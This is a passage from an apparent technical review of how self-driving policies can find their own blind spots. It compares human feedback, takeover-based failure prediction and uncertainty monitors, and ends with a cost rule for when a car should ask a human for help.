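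Neither test involved driving, and the method requires the observer to know the best action and every feature that matters. It could show that a policy ignores crossings that are in its input, but not that crossings matter if nobody had listed them as a feature. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that with very noisy data it may be impossible to tell a blind spot from ordinary carelessness, unless the observer already has a good idea of how common each is.

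### Supervisors with different standards

All these methods assume one supervisor or treat several as if they were one. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the competence-aware system to a team of remote operators. The model predicts each operator's feedback separately and accounts for the operator's condition, such as being tired or busy.

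They illustrate the benefit with a robot that can reach its best destination only by crossing ice. An expert operator can steer it across, but an apprentice will probably let it slide into the water, and each is on duty half the time. A model that does not distinguish between them estimates that humans succeed on ice about 50% of the time, which is wrong for both operators. As a result, the robot always avoids the ice, even when the expert is available.

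Labels can also look unpredictable when supervisors have different standards. If one supervisor always lets the car overtake the van and another always stops it from doing so, the pooled labels look unpredictable even though each supervisor is consistent. A search for missing features might then find a false explanation. For example, if the stricter supervisor works evenings, darkness will predict the interventions well, and the car will learn to ask for help with stopped vans after dark.

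Using a separate model for each supervisor prevents this, but it doesn't show which supervisor is right, so the developer still has to choose one standard for the map of blind spots.

Supervisors' standards can also be hard to distinguish from their reaction times. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, supervisors who deliberately waited were in effect applying a more tolerant standard, but their labels came late, like those of supervisors who were slow to react.

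### When to add a feature and when to flag

Adding a feature can repair a blind spot if the car can sense the feature and the recordings include situations with and without it. The policy must then learn how to act on the new information. Basich and colleagues leave out this step. They assume that the robot already performs well wherever it is allowed to act alone, and they use the new feature only to decide when the robot needs a human.

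This would still help considerably with the stopped van. If its input included crossings, the car would ask for help only when the van had stopped at one, and it could overtake other vans without asking. The policy would need further training that included crossings before the car could wait at them without help.

A substitute feature provides part of the missing information. The delivery robot could roughly estimate the number of pedestrians from the time of day, but a car that relied on this estimate would not anticipate a crowd leaving a late concert. Such a feature can reduce the number of false alarms, but the remaining cases still need to be flagged.

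When the car cannot sense the danger or anything related to it, it can rely only on the flag. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of black ice and of obstacles in dense fog, and notes that a human can restrict what the system does alone even if the system cannot represent the reason. A supervisor who knows about black ice could require supervision on a particular bridge all winter, but this would cause many needless interruptions on days when the bridge is dry.

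A flag is also safer after a single unexplained intervention, even if the car's sensors recorded the cause. With only one example, any detail unique to that scene, such as the lettering on the van, predicts the intervention perfectly. Engineers would need more examples, or a person who can recognise the danger in the recording, before they could rely on a new feature to predict when overtaking is safe.

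## Can records of human takeovers predict where a car will fail?

Test fleets can supply far more examples than a few supervisors could, because companies record each time a human takes control of an automated car. A model trained on these records can predict many takeovers several seconds ahead, but it also raises many false alarms. A takeover shows only that automated driving ended, not that the policy was about to fail.

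### How a takeover becomes a label

Engineers label the last few seconds of recording before each takeover "failure" and stretches of driving without a takeover "normal". A model separate from the driving policy learns to tell the two apart. On the road, it uses the most recent seconds of driving to estimate the probability that a takeover will follow. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system warns the driver.

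As with corrections in the video games, the policy drives and a human interrupts, but here the label covers a whole stretch of driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road two seconds before the driver brakes, and engineers label the ten seconds before the braking "failure". For the first eight seconds, the pedestrian is on the pavement and the policy is driving well. The model cannot learn from those eight seconds that the policy fails to brake for pedestrians, though it may learn at most that takeovers are common on busy streets.

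### Predictions from BMW's test cars

Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a classifier to predict disengagements, when either the driver or the car's own safety system ends automated driving. They used three months of recordings from BMW research vehicles, taking up to ten seconds of data before each disengagement. The classifier, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), received only the car's state data, such as its speed and steering angle, and the number of objects the car had detected. It predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

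The group then tried other inputs. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used the car's planned paths, with data from six months of tests that included more than 2,600 disengagements. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) averaged the probabilities from two models, one using state data and the other using camera images. The camera model recognised difficult scenes, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead. The state model detected sudden braking or swerving just before the disengagement.

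Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, reported the average accuracy for each input:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| State data | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

Seven seconds ahead, the combined model predicted over 86% of failures, with false alarms in fewer than 15% of normal sequences.

This would be much less useful on the road than it sounds. The late-fusion study used 14 hours of automated driving, and the Technical University of Munich's press release about it, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, mentions around 2,500 interventions, which would be one every 20 seconds. The 14 hours therefore probably consist of selected ten-second sequences, about half of which ended in a disengagement.

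Suppose a car has one disengagement per hour, and the model makes one prediction for each ten-second stretch of driving. The driver would get about 54 false alarms an hour at a false-alarm rate of 15%, and less than one correct warning. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.24% for false alarms to be no more common than correct warnings.

TUM also acknowledges that the system can recognise only situations like those in its records. If the fleet has never encountered an ambulance, the system has no takeovers involving one to learn from.

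### Labels without takeovers

BMW's recordings were not public, and researchers without such data had to get their labels another way. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, compared a driving model with human drivers. They had about 150,000 camera sequences from Switzerland, recorded while a human drove. At each moment $t$, they counted a failure if

$$|A_t-\bar A_t|\ge T_a \quad\text{or}\quad |S_t-\bar S_t|\ge T_s,$$

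where $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed, $\bar A_t$ and $\bar S_t$ are the model's, and $T_a$ and $T_s$ are the largest differences allowed. A second model learned to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

A third of the data trained the driving model, another third trained the failure predictor, and the last third tested both. The predictor needed its own data because a driving model makes unusually few errors on the examples it learned from.

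Hecker and colleagues then simulated a car that hands over control in the scenes with the highest predicted risk. In the most lenient test, a failure meant a difference of at least 10 degrees in steering-wheel angle or 5 km/h in speed. With a human driving 25% of the time, they reported a safety gain of 154% over handing control to the human at regular intervals. If this figure compares remaining failures, about 30% of the car's failures remained, compared with 75% under regular hand-overs. Under the strictest definition, 5 degrees or 2 km/h, the gain was only 19%, possibly because small variations in human driving made the labels noisy. The predictor also did better than a measure of the driving model's own uncertainty.

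These labels mark where the model's action differed from the human's, so they share the weaknesses of demonstrations. The driving model was not given the human's destination. If it went straight at a junction where the human turned, the label was "failure", even though both choices may have been safe. Hecker and colleagues found that failures were especially common at intersections and attributed this partly to the missing route.

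*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which uses mismatches between the policy and an expert while the policy is still learning. It builds on DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches. SafeDAgger reduces the number of labels needed by training a classifier, the "safety policy", to predict where the learner will deviate from the expert. The expert drives only in those states, and the learner trains on what the expert did there.

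Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator with a rule-based controller as the expert. The controller had exact data on lanes and nearby cars, while the learner had only a camera image. The learner was counted as unsafe when its steering differed from the controller's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Differences in braking did not count.

A learner trained only by imitation completed its test laps without leaving the track when the safety policy could hand over to the controller. The controller drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly by itself, so the method improves the policy as well as flagging states where it may fail. In sample images, the safety policy seemed to react to nearby cars and sharp bends, which suggests that it had learned to recognise difficult driving in general, much like BMW's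 camera model.

### A threshold set by human interventions

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human decided when to take over and kept control until the car was safe again. The policy learned from the human's actions during these recoveries. It consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' proposed actions differed.

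Each time the human took over, the software logged the policy's doubt at that moment. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of the logged values. They left out earlier ones because those came from less-trained versions of the policy. A fleet's older records can have the same problem, because a takeover from last year may reflect a fault that engineers have already fixed.

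In a simulation, the policy had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. It collided about every 130 metres on average when it started in states above the threshold, and about every 1,650 metres when it started below the threshold. It also left the road 20 times less often when it started below the threshold. The threshold clearly separated riskier states from safer ones, but the policy still collided far too often in the safer ones.

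Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles. Their policy had no collisions in a short test, but they cautioned that there was too little data for firm conclusions. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, not to hand over control during a drive, which they left to future work.

The threshold is an average of the logged doubt values. Unless a few unusually high values pull that average up, roughly half of the interventions used to set the threshold happened when doubt was below it. In those cases, the human saw a reason to take over, but the threshold would not have flagged the situation.

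### What recent methods do with takeovers

Recent work uses takeovers to retrain policies and to decide when to ask for help. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses them only for retraining, and simulates them because no public data was available. A rule-based expert with perfect information ran alongside an end-to-end driving policy and took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the policy's. The policy then learned to imitate the expert's actions and to prefer them to its own.

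Over repeated rounds of this training, the policy's driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 61.8 to 71.4, and its success rate from 25% to 41%. Progress stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which lacks some information it needs at junctions. For example, it detects traffic lights but does not recognise whether they are red or green. Takeovers at red lights can teach such a policy to stop more often at traffic lights, but not to stop only when they are red. *TakeAD* also has no warning model to flag this problem.

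*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes AIM, a method that flags states by learning a score for each combination of state and action. In states where the expert has intervened, AIM trains the score towards −1 for the expert's action and towards +1 for the policy's action if the two differ enough. It also passes scores back to earlier states, so that the car can ask for help before it makes a mistake.

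The car asks for help when the score is in the top 5% for states it has driven through by itself. This threshold depends on rank, so it doesn't measure how dangerous those states are. A good policy and a bad one could have the same share of states above it.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, AIM's policy reached its destination in 82% of test drives, compared with 84% for the expert. ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in states that are unfamiliar or seem likely to end in failure, reached 58% with about the same amount of expert data as AIM. AIM's success rate fell to 57% when Cai and colleagues stopped passing scores back to earlier states. HG-DAgger reached 61%, but with only half as much expert data, so the comparison is less even.

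These figures measure how well the policy drove alone after training, not how many dangerous states AIM missed. The expert was a neural network that the researchers assumed to be correct, and no humans took part. AIM therefore shows that intervention data can teach a car when to ask for help, but not that data from real drivers would work.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark based on real everyday driving, tests whether a model can predict from five seconds of data that the driver will soon take back control. Its stricter version leaves out the driver's pedal and steering inputs and ends each recording at least one second before a takeover, so that a model cannot score well just by detecting that the driver's foot is already on the brake. *BATON* tests warnings and does not change the driving policy.

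*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines cars closing in on the vehicle ahead. It measures "excess looming", roughly how much faster that vehicle grows in the driver's view than it would with typical human braking. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20% for each 0.01 per second increase in excess looming. A model using this measure did not prove more accurate than a flexible tree-based model, but it helps explain why people intervene. They may take over because the car brakes later than they would, even if it would have stopped in time.

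### What a takeover label leaves out

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, because they were uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or did not trust the car enough. It also cites a study that found one accident per 178 disengagements. Some of the other 177 takeovers may have prevented an accident, but nobody can observe what the policy would have done if the driver had not taken over.

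A model can therefore score well overall but still predict dangerous situations poorly. Suppose 80% of takeovers are due to discomfort and 20% to real danger. A model that predicts 95% of the discomfort takeovers but only half of the dangerous ones would still predict 86% of all takeovers, the same share as the BMW model. Engineers would have to score the two groups separately to notice the problem.

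Takeover records often don't show clearly why the human took over, which makes it difficult to predict from them where a car will fail. In the remote-driving tests described in *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a safety driver takes over by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel, and neither action shows the reason. Written reports help only if they are specific. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analysed more than 2,500 disengagements reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2021 and found many descriptions ambiguous, partly because companies gave different amounts of detail.

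When the car initiates a disengagement, its software has already detected a problem, so predicting these disengagements gives the driver more time but does not reveal failures that the car would have missed. BMW's data included both car-initiated and human-initiated disengagements, so the model's overall accuracy does not measure how well it predicted the takeovers that only a human saw a need for.

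Late reactions do less harm when one label covers a whole window of driving than when each action has its own label. If a driver reacts one second late, the mistake still falls within a ten-second window. But the longer the window, the more harmless driving it includes, and the harder it is to find out what went wrong.

Drivers also differ in how soon they intervene. A model trained on a few cautious drivers may learn their habits and warn everyone else too often. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis* guards against this by testing on drivers whose data it did not use for training. BMW's results would be easier to interpret with a similar test, because the same driver's habits could appear in both the training and test data.

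The most serious gap in takeover records is errors that nobody notices. If the car drives on in front of an ambulance and the driver doesn't react, the recording enters the data as "normal", and the model learns to treat the situation as safe. If the model gives a warning there anyway, the test counts it as a false alarm, so a model could improve its score by not warning about dangers that drivers overlook.

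*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that better automation probably makes drivers less able to take over when they need to. Takeovers would then become rarer, and their absence would be weaker evidence that the car was driving well.

### Why an aliased state gets only a risk rate

Even perfect labels would not let a predictor separate situations that look the same to it. If it receives only the policy's observation $o$, the best it can do is learn the average takeover rate across all the real states $s$ that produce $o$:

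$$P(\text{takeover}\mid o)=\sum_{s:\,O(s)=o}P(s\mid o)\,P(\text{takeover}\mid s).$$

Suppose one in a thousand large white vehicles behind the car is an ambulance. The driver takes over in 90% of encounters with an ambulance and, out of nervousness, in 0.1% of encounters with other large white vehicles. The takeover rate across all large white vehicles is then about 0.19%, and the predictor gives this figure for each of them, including the ambulances. The driver therefore gets a warning for every large white vehicle if the warning threshold is below 0.19%, and for none of them if it is above.

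A blind-spot model with the same inputs should flag the observation after a single confirmed failure. The takeover predictor estimates only how often drivers intervene, and that rate can be very low for a rare but deadly danger.

HG-DAgger has the same limitation, because its doubt depends only on the policy's observation. If a human takes over because of an ambulance, the software logs a doubt value as low as for any familiar white vehicle. This lowers the average logged value, and with it the threshold. Suppose half the logged values are 1.0 and the other half, all from ambulances, are 0.1. The threshold falls from 1.0 to 0.55, so the software flags more unfamiliar but harmless states, but it still doesn't flag the ambulance, whose doubt is 0.1.

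A predictor can do better if it receives information the policy lacks. If the policy works from a list of detected objects that records an ambulance as a car, a predictor with access to the camera images could still learn to recognise the ambulance's markings. A few seconds of history might also help, such as when other cars have begun to pull over. SafeDAgger's safety policy has neither advantage. Its input comes from one of the last layers of the driving network, so it cannot recover a distinction the network has already discarded.

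## Can the policy's own uncertainty reveal its blind spots?

Labels and takeovers are slow to collect because both need a human. Another approach, which needs no human, measures how unsure the driving policy is about its action, or how unfamiliar the scene is, and warns when the value is high. This works well on roads and in weather missing from the training data. It fails in aliased states, such as the ambulance case, because the policy is confident there.

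### Two kinds of uncertainty and three ways to measure them

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. A policy trained on only three roundabouts has high epistemic uncertainty at a fourth, and training on more roundabouts would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from outcomes that vary even with ample data. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, another million recordings won't make the next driver's choice easier to predict. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) treats a network's total uncertainty as the sum of the two.

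Aliasing adds to aleatoric uncertainty, because whether a large white vehicle is an ambulance varies at random as far as the policy's input goes.

Engineers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, which is several copies of the policy that learn from the same data but start with different random weights, and measuring how much the copies disagree. They tend to agree where training data was plentiful and disagree where it was sparse.

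Dropout sampling gets a similar measure from one network. The software runs the same camera image through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures the spread of the outputs.

An autoencoder is a network, separate from the driving policy, that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary driving, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a scene is.

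### Why the ambulance looks certain

Suppose the policy chooses between driving on and pulling over, and gives pulling over a probability of $p$. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the policy is certain and 1 bit when both actions are equally likely. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a policy that fits the data perfectly will set $p=0.001$. Its entropy is then about 0.011 bits, barely more than zero.

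For an ensemble of $K$ policies with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and average $\bar p$, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The second part is zero whenever all the policies give the same probability. Four idealised cases show what the ensemble can and cannot register:

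| Situation | Probabilities in the ensemble | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| White vehicle behind, no ambulances in training | 0 of pulling over, in every policy | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| White vehicle behind, 1 in 1,000 an ambulance in training | 0.001 of pulling over, in every policy | 0.011 bits | 0 bits |
| Obstacle that drivers pass on either side | 0.5 of going left, in every policy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
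| Unfamiliar junction | 0 of stopping in half the policies, 1 in the other half | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the top row, every policy learned from the same ambulance-free data, so they all drive on. Adding ambulances to the data hardly helps, because the outcome then varies slightly but the policies still agree. The harmless obstacle has almost 90 times the entropy of the ambulance case. An engineer could set the warning threshold below 0.011 bits, but the car would then also warn wherever drivers depart from their usual action once in a thousand times, for any reason.

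Entropy measures how much the right action varies, not how much harm a wrong one would do. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in 2020 that uncertainty estimates are also misleading when a policy's representation leaves out something important, and that the policy then makes its mistakes where its confidence is high.

### Unfamiliar roads

Uncertainty is much more useful when the policy's input does show a change. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble to imitate a simulator's autopilot in one town. They then tested it on CARNOVEL, their own set of driving tasks with features that the town lacked, such as hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns.

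Robust imitative planning (RIP) uses disagreement among an ensemble of models to choose a safer path as well as to give a warning. Each model scores a possible path by the log-probability that the expert would drive it. The variance of these scores for a path measures how much the models disagree about it. The worst-case version of RIP picks the path whose lowest score from any model is highest.

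Suppose three models give path A scores of −1, −1 and −6, and path B scores of −3, −3 and −4. Path A has the better average, but according to one model, the expert would almost never take it. RIP picks path B because its lowest score is −4, compared with −6 for path A.

Worst-case RIP completed 42% of the roundabout drives without an infraction, compared with 20% for a similar planner that used a single model. On hills it completed 87.5%, compared with 70%. On odd turns it completed 87%, compared with 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Filos and colleagues also recorded each method's uncertainty four seconds before impact in 50 crash scenes per method. The ensemble's disagreement was a useful warning sign, unlike the single model's score for its own path.

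RIP would not help with the ambulance. All the models would give a high score to driving on, so the lowest of those scores would be high too.

### Unfamiliar weather and faulty policies

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) used autoencoders to warn when a car was about to crash or leave the road. They trained their tool, SelfOracle, on images of sunny laps in a driving simulator. They then tested it on 72 simulations driven by three lane-keeping policies, most of them with rain, snow, fog or changing daylight. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in the familiar sunny conditions.

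With one policy and one type of autoencoder, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate rose from 4% in sunshine to 13% in changed weather and light, the conditions it was meant for. It predicted 149 of the 196 failures in those conditions but also gave 304 false alarms, so about two out of three warnings were wrong. Rain can cause a false alarm because it changes the image even when the policy can cope with it.

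SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a statistical distribution to the errors from sunny laps and choosing the value that only, say, 1% of them should exceed. This limits false alarms on similar laps. Even methods with formal "conformal" guarantees need the calibration data to resemble the conditions on the road in some way.

SelfOracle could still miss the ambulance, even though its autoencoder works from the camera image and doesn't depend on the list of detected objects that the policy may receive, because it averages the error over every pixel. In the example that Stocco and colleagues give, the 1% threshold is about 70% above the average error. If an ambulance fills 2% of the image and the autoencoder rebuilds it with ten times the usual error, the average rises by only 18%, which is too little to trigger a warning.

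Grewal and colleagues compared SelfOracle with ensembles and dropout sampling on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures happened in bad weather, and others in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately used badly trained policies. The table gives averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before the car left the track.

| Monitor | Warnings that were right | Failures predicted | Failures of faulty policies predicted |
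|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Dropout sampling, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 95% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 57% |

SelfOracle did badly with the faulty policies because the sunny scenes resembled its training images, even when the policy was about to fail. The ensembles did much better, and an ensemble of five needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image. Failures were harder to predict further ahead, and in moderately bad weather the ensemble of 50 predicted 70% of them three seconds in advance.

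Grewal and colleagues trained their ensembles separately, kept only networks that drove well, and appear to have run them on recordings of the faulty policies' drives. If so, their result for faulty policies shows that a good ensemble can detect another policy's drift towards the edge of the road, but not that a faulty policy's own uncertainty rises before it fails.

Each monitor's figures also come from its best-performing threshold, so a threshold chosen in advance could do worse. The only task was to stay on the track, and nothing in the test required different actions in scenes that looked the same.

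### Monitors for recent driving models

Recent end-to-end models handle traffic, junctions and signals, and researchers now monitor their internal workings as well as their outputs. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested two such monitors on three driving models in simulation.

The simpler design, temporal consistency, measures how much the car's recent plans and controls change from one moment to the next. It treats an unstable plan as a sign of trouble and needs no examples of failure.

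The other design is Liang and colleagues' own Structured Representation Probe, or SRP. The driving models represent other road users, the car's plan and the map as separate sets of numbers. SRP learns which patterns in each set tend to precede a failure, then combines them into one risk score. A single high-risk item can dominate the score, but the score doesn't rise merely because a scene contains more items. SRP has at most about 2,300 parameters and leaves the driving model unchanged.

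SRP trains on failures, so it is not a pure measure of uncertainty. It still needs no human labels, because the simulator records collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. The two seconds before such an event count as dangerous.

The researchers set both monitors to raise a false alarm in 5% of safe frames. A missed failure counts as zero seconds in the warning times below.

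| Driving model | Monitor | Dangerous frames flagged | Failures with any warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 14.5% | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 30.0% | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 17.5% | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 43.9% | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 28.0% | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
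| VAD | SRP | 55.9% | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

A false-alarm rate of 5% amounts to three seconds of false warnings in every minute of safe driving. The average warning times are also short, all under 1.5 seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite three seconds as enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph.

The last two columns make the monitors look better than they are, because a single flagged frame in the two seconds (40 simulator steps) before a failure counts as a warning. A monitor that flagged 5% of steps at random would give a "warning" before 87% of failures, with an average warning time of 1.17 seconds. It would also turn on and off about once a second, which drivers would not tolerate. The number of separate false alarms therefore matters as much as the share of frames falsely flagged. The better evidence for SRP is that it flagged 30% to 56% of dangerous frames but only 5% of safe ones.

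Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand and tested on new routes, SRP's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%. It gave some warning before 50% to 72% of failures, and the average warning time was 0.73 to 1.18 seconds. SRP therefore carried over fairly well to new routes.

Neither design solves the ambulance problem. A car that confidently drives on in front of an ambulance has a stable plan, so temporal consistency gives no warning. SRP could in principle learn that large white vehicles sometimes precede a failure, but it counts failing to make way as a failure only if it ends in a collision.

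### Familiar scenes in which the plan is wrong

On ordinary roads, a scene's novelty can be almost useless as a warning of failure. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors for the driving policy VAD on recordings of real driving. They counted a failure when VAD's planned path averaged more than two metres from the human driver's over three seconds, or when it would have hit another road user.

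One monitor measured how unusual VAD's internal representation of the camera image was. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The same measure on VAD's overhead representation of the scene scored 0.53. A classifier trained on examples of failure reached 0.84 using VAD's internal planning data. VAD's internal data could therefore help predict failures, but how unusual a scene appeared was a poor predictor of them.

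A classifier scored 0.90 without access to the model's internals, using only the car's motion, its planned path and the driving command. Adding the planning data did not improve the score. SRP's advantage may therefore come partly from training on failures rather than from reading the model's internals, because Liang and colleagues compared it with monitors that apparently had no such training.

The high scores are also limited because many of these "failures" were differences from the human's path that may have been harmless. When Advani and colleagues tested whether the classifiers could predict which planned paths would pass within a metre of another road user, both kinds scored only about 0.70. The recordings also cannot show how early a warning would come or what the car would have done next.

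Vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into actions, can produce several different actions for the same input. Engineers might therefore sample a few actions and treat variation among them as doubt. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots rather than cars, points out that this mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, because the model stays fixed. It instead introduces small perturbations and measures how much the predicted actions differ, which requires no further training. This should prevent needless warnings when, for example, a robot can grip a cup from either side. The method would not help if the perturbed versions all produced the same wrong action.

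### Would better sensors and larger models solve the problem?

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that aliasing comes from crude inputs. A policy that receives detailed images from all around the car, and has learned from very varied pictures, should rarely represent an ambulance as a white van. *VLA-R* (2025), for example, builds a driving system on a pretrained vision-language model, which its developers say can recognise a wide range of objects without driving-specific training.

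This reply is strong because better inputs would turn some aliased states into unfamiliar ones. If the policy's input distinguishes an ambulance from a van but the driving data contained no ambulances, the copies in an ensemble may disagree about how to react to one. That disagreement would give the car the warning it lacked before.

But the copies might still agree. Suppose the policy has an input for ambulances that was always zero in training, as on the 2019 highway. The training data then has no effect on the weights attached to that input. If they keep their random starting values, the copies may disagree the first time an ambulance appears. Many training methods, though, shrink unused weights towards zero. The ambulance input would then have no effect on any copy's output, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty about it.

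Better sensors will still miss some things, such as black ice or a child behind a parked van. As sensors improve, the remaining blind spots will probably depend on rarer or subtler differences, which supervisors will take longer to find. The case for human feedback therefore weakens for known problems such as ambulances, but not for dangers nobody has anticipated.

### What each approach catches

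Human feedback and internal uncertainty fail in different places:

| Situation | Policy's uncertainty | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Snow at night, missing from training | Usually high, so the car gets a warning | No warning unless a supervisor has labelled something similar |
| Ambulance that looks like a white van | Close to zero, so no warning | One correct intervention marks the observation |
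| Red trees that make no difference to driving | Possibly high, causing a false alarm | Approvals show that the policy copes |
| Obstacle with space on both sides | High entropy but little disagreement | Approval of either side, if the supervisor judges the policy's action |
| Lookalike danger that no supervisor has encountered | Close to zero, so no warning | No warning |

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to warn when either one does. This covers the first two rows, but the false alarms add up. If uncertainty flags 5% of safe driving and the blind-spot model flags 3%, the car could give false warnings during up to 8% of safe driving.

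Averaging the two scores would be a mistake. If the blind-spot model gives the white vehicle a probability of 0.95 and the uncertainty score is 0.01, the average is 0.48, which falls below a threshold of 0.5, so the blind spot would be missed. Low uncertainty is not evidence against a human warning, because the human is there to find errors the policy makes confidently.

Researchers have more often combined internal signals with each other than with human judgement. *ReAP* (2026), another study of robots, describes a monitor called FIPER that uses both the novelty of the scene and uncertainty about the action. Using both may help separate strange but manageable scenes from dangerous ones. An aliased state would pass both tests, because the scene is not novel and the policy is not uncertain about its action.

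A car can also use its uncertainty to decide when to ask for human help. AdaRIP, an extension of RIP by Filos and colleagues, requests a demonstration when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, then updates the models with that demonstration. The simulator's autopilot provided the demonstrations in place of a human expert. Success on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, although Filos and colleagues warn that the models can forget earlier skills as they learn new ones.

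This makes good use of a supervisor's time on unfamiliar roads, but it never produces a label for the ambulance, because the ensemble never disagrees about it. The supervisor would also have to check some confident decisions. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance and the supervisor checks a random tenth of encounters with such vehicles, the first ambulance label will take 10,000 encounters on average, compared with 1,000 if the supervisor checks them all.

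Another option is to measure the blind-spot model's uncertainty instead of the driving policy's. An observation with one approval and one with a hundred may both get a low risk score, but several blind-spot models trained on different samples of the labels should disagree more about the first. The car could then ask for feedback where labels are sparse, even if the driving policy is confident. None of the studies described here tested this.

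Simulation could supply some of the missing labels. *EvoEye* (2026) proposes using a monitor to predict collisions from a driving system's internal signals, then using the monitor's results to choose which simulations to run next. The simulator labels each moment using information about the scene that the monitor does not receive. This search can find failures nobody anticipated, but only if the simulator contains the objects and behaviour that cause them and the failures end in a collision.

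## What should the car do when it reaches a flagged state?

A warning helps only if the car can take a safer action than the policy's usual one. But precautions can also cause problems. A car that slows for every large white vehicle delays its passengers, and one that stops for every such vehicle may cause a crash. The right response therefore depends on how likely an error is, how serious it would be, and how much delay or danger the precaution would cause.

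### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the car can either drive on alone or ask a helper. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's action is unacceptable in this encounter, $L$ the cost of such an error, $c$ the cost of asking, and $h$ the probability that the helper gives a wrong answer. Driving on costs $pL$ on average. Asking costs $c$ every time, plus $hL$ on average for the helper's errors. The car should therefore ask when

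$$pL>c+hL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>h+\frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, and the helper is wrong once in 2,000 answers, the car should ask when its risk of error exceeds $0.0005+0.001=0.0015$, or about 1 in 670.

A classifier that picks the more likely of two classes uses a threshold of one half, which is over 300 times too high here. At a risk of 0.4, a car with that threshold would drive on and incur an average penalty of 400, while asking would incur a penalty of only 1.5. A threshold of one half would be right only if the penalty for asking were about half the penalty for the error it might prevent.

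The threshold for asking can't fall below the helper's error rate. Asking when the risk is lower than that rate would make driving less safe, even if asking carried no penalty, because the helper would be wrong more often than the policy. If the penalty for an error were a million instead of a thousand, the threshold would fall only to about 0.0005.

The rule belongs to an older literature on classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed when a recognition system should reject a case because its most likely answer is too uncertain. If each rejection carries a fixed penalty and the helper makes no errors, the rule reduces to $p>c/L$.

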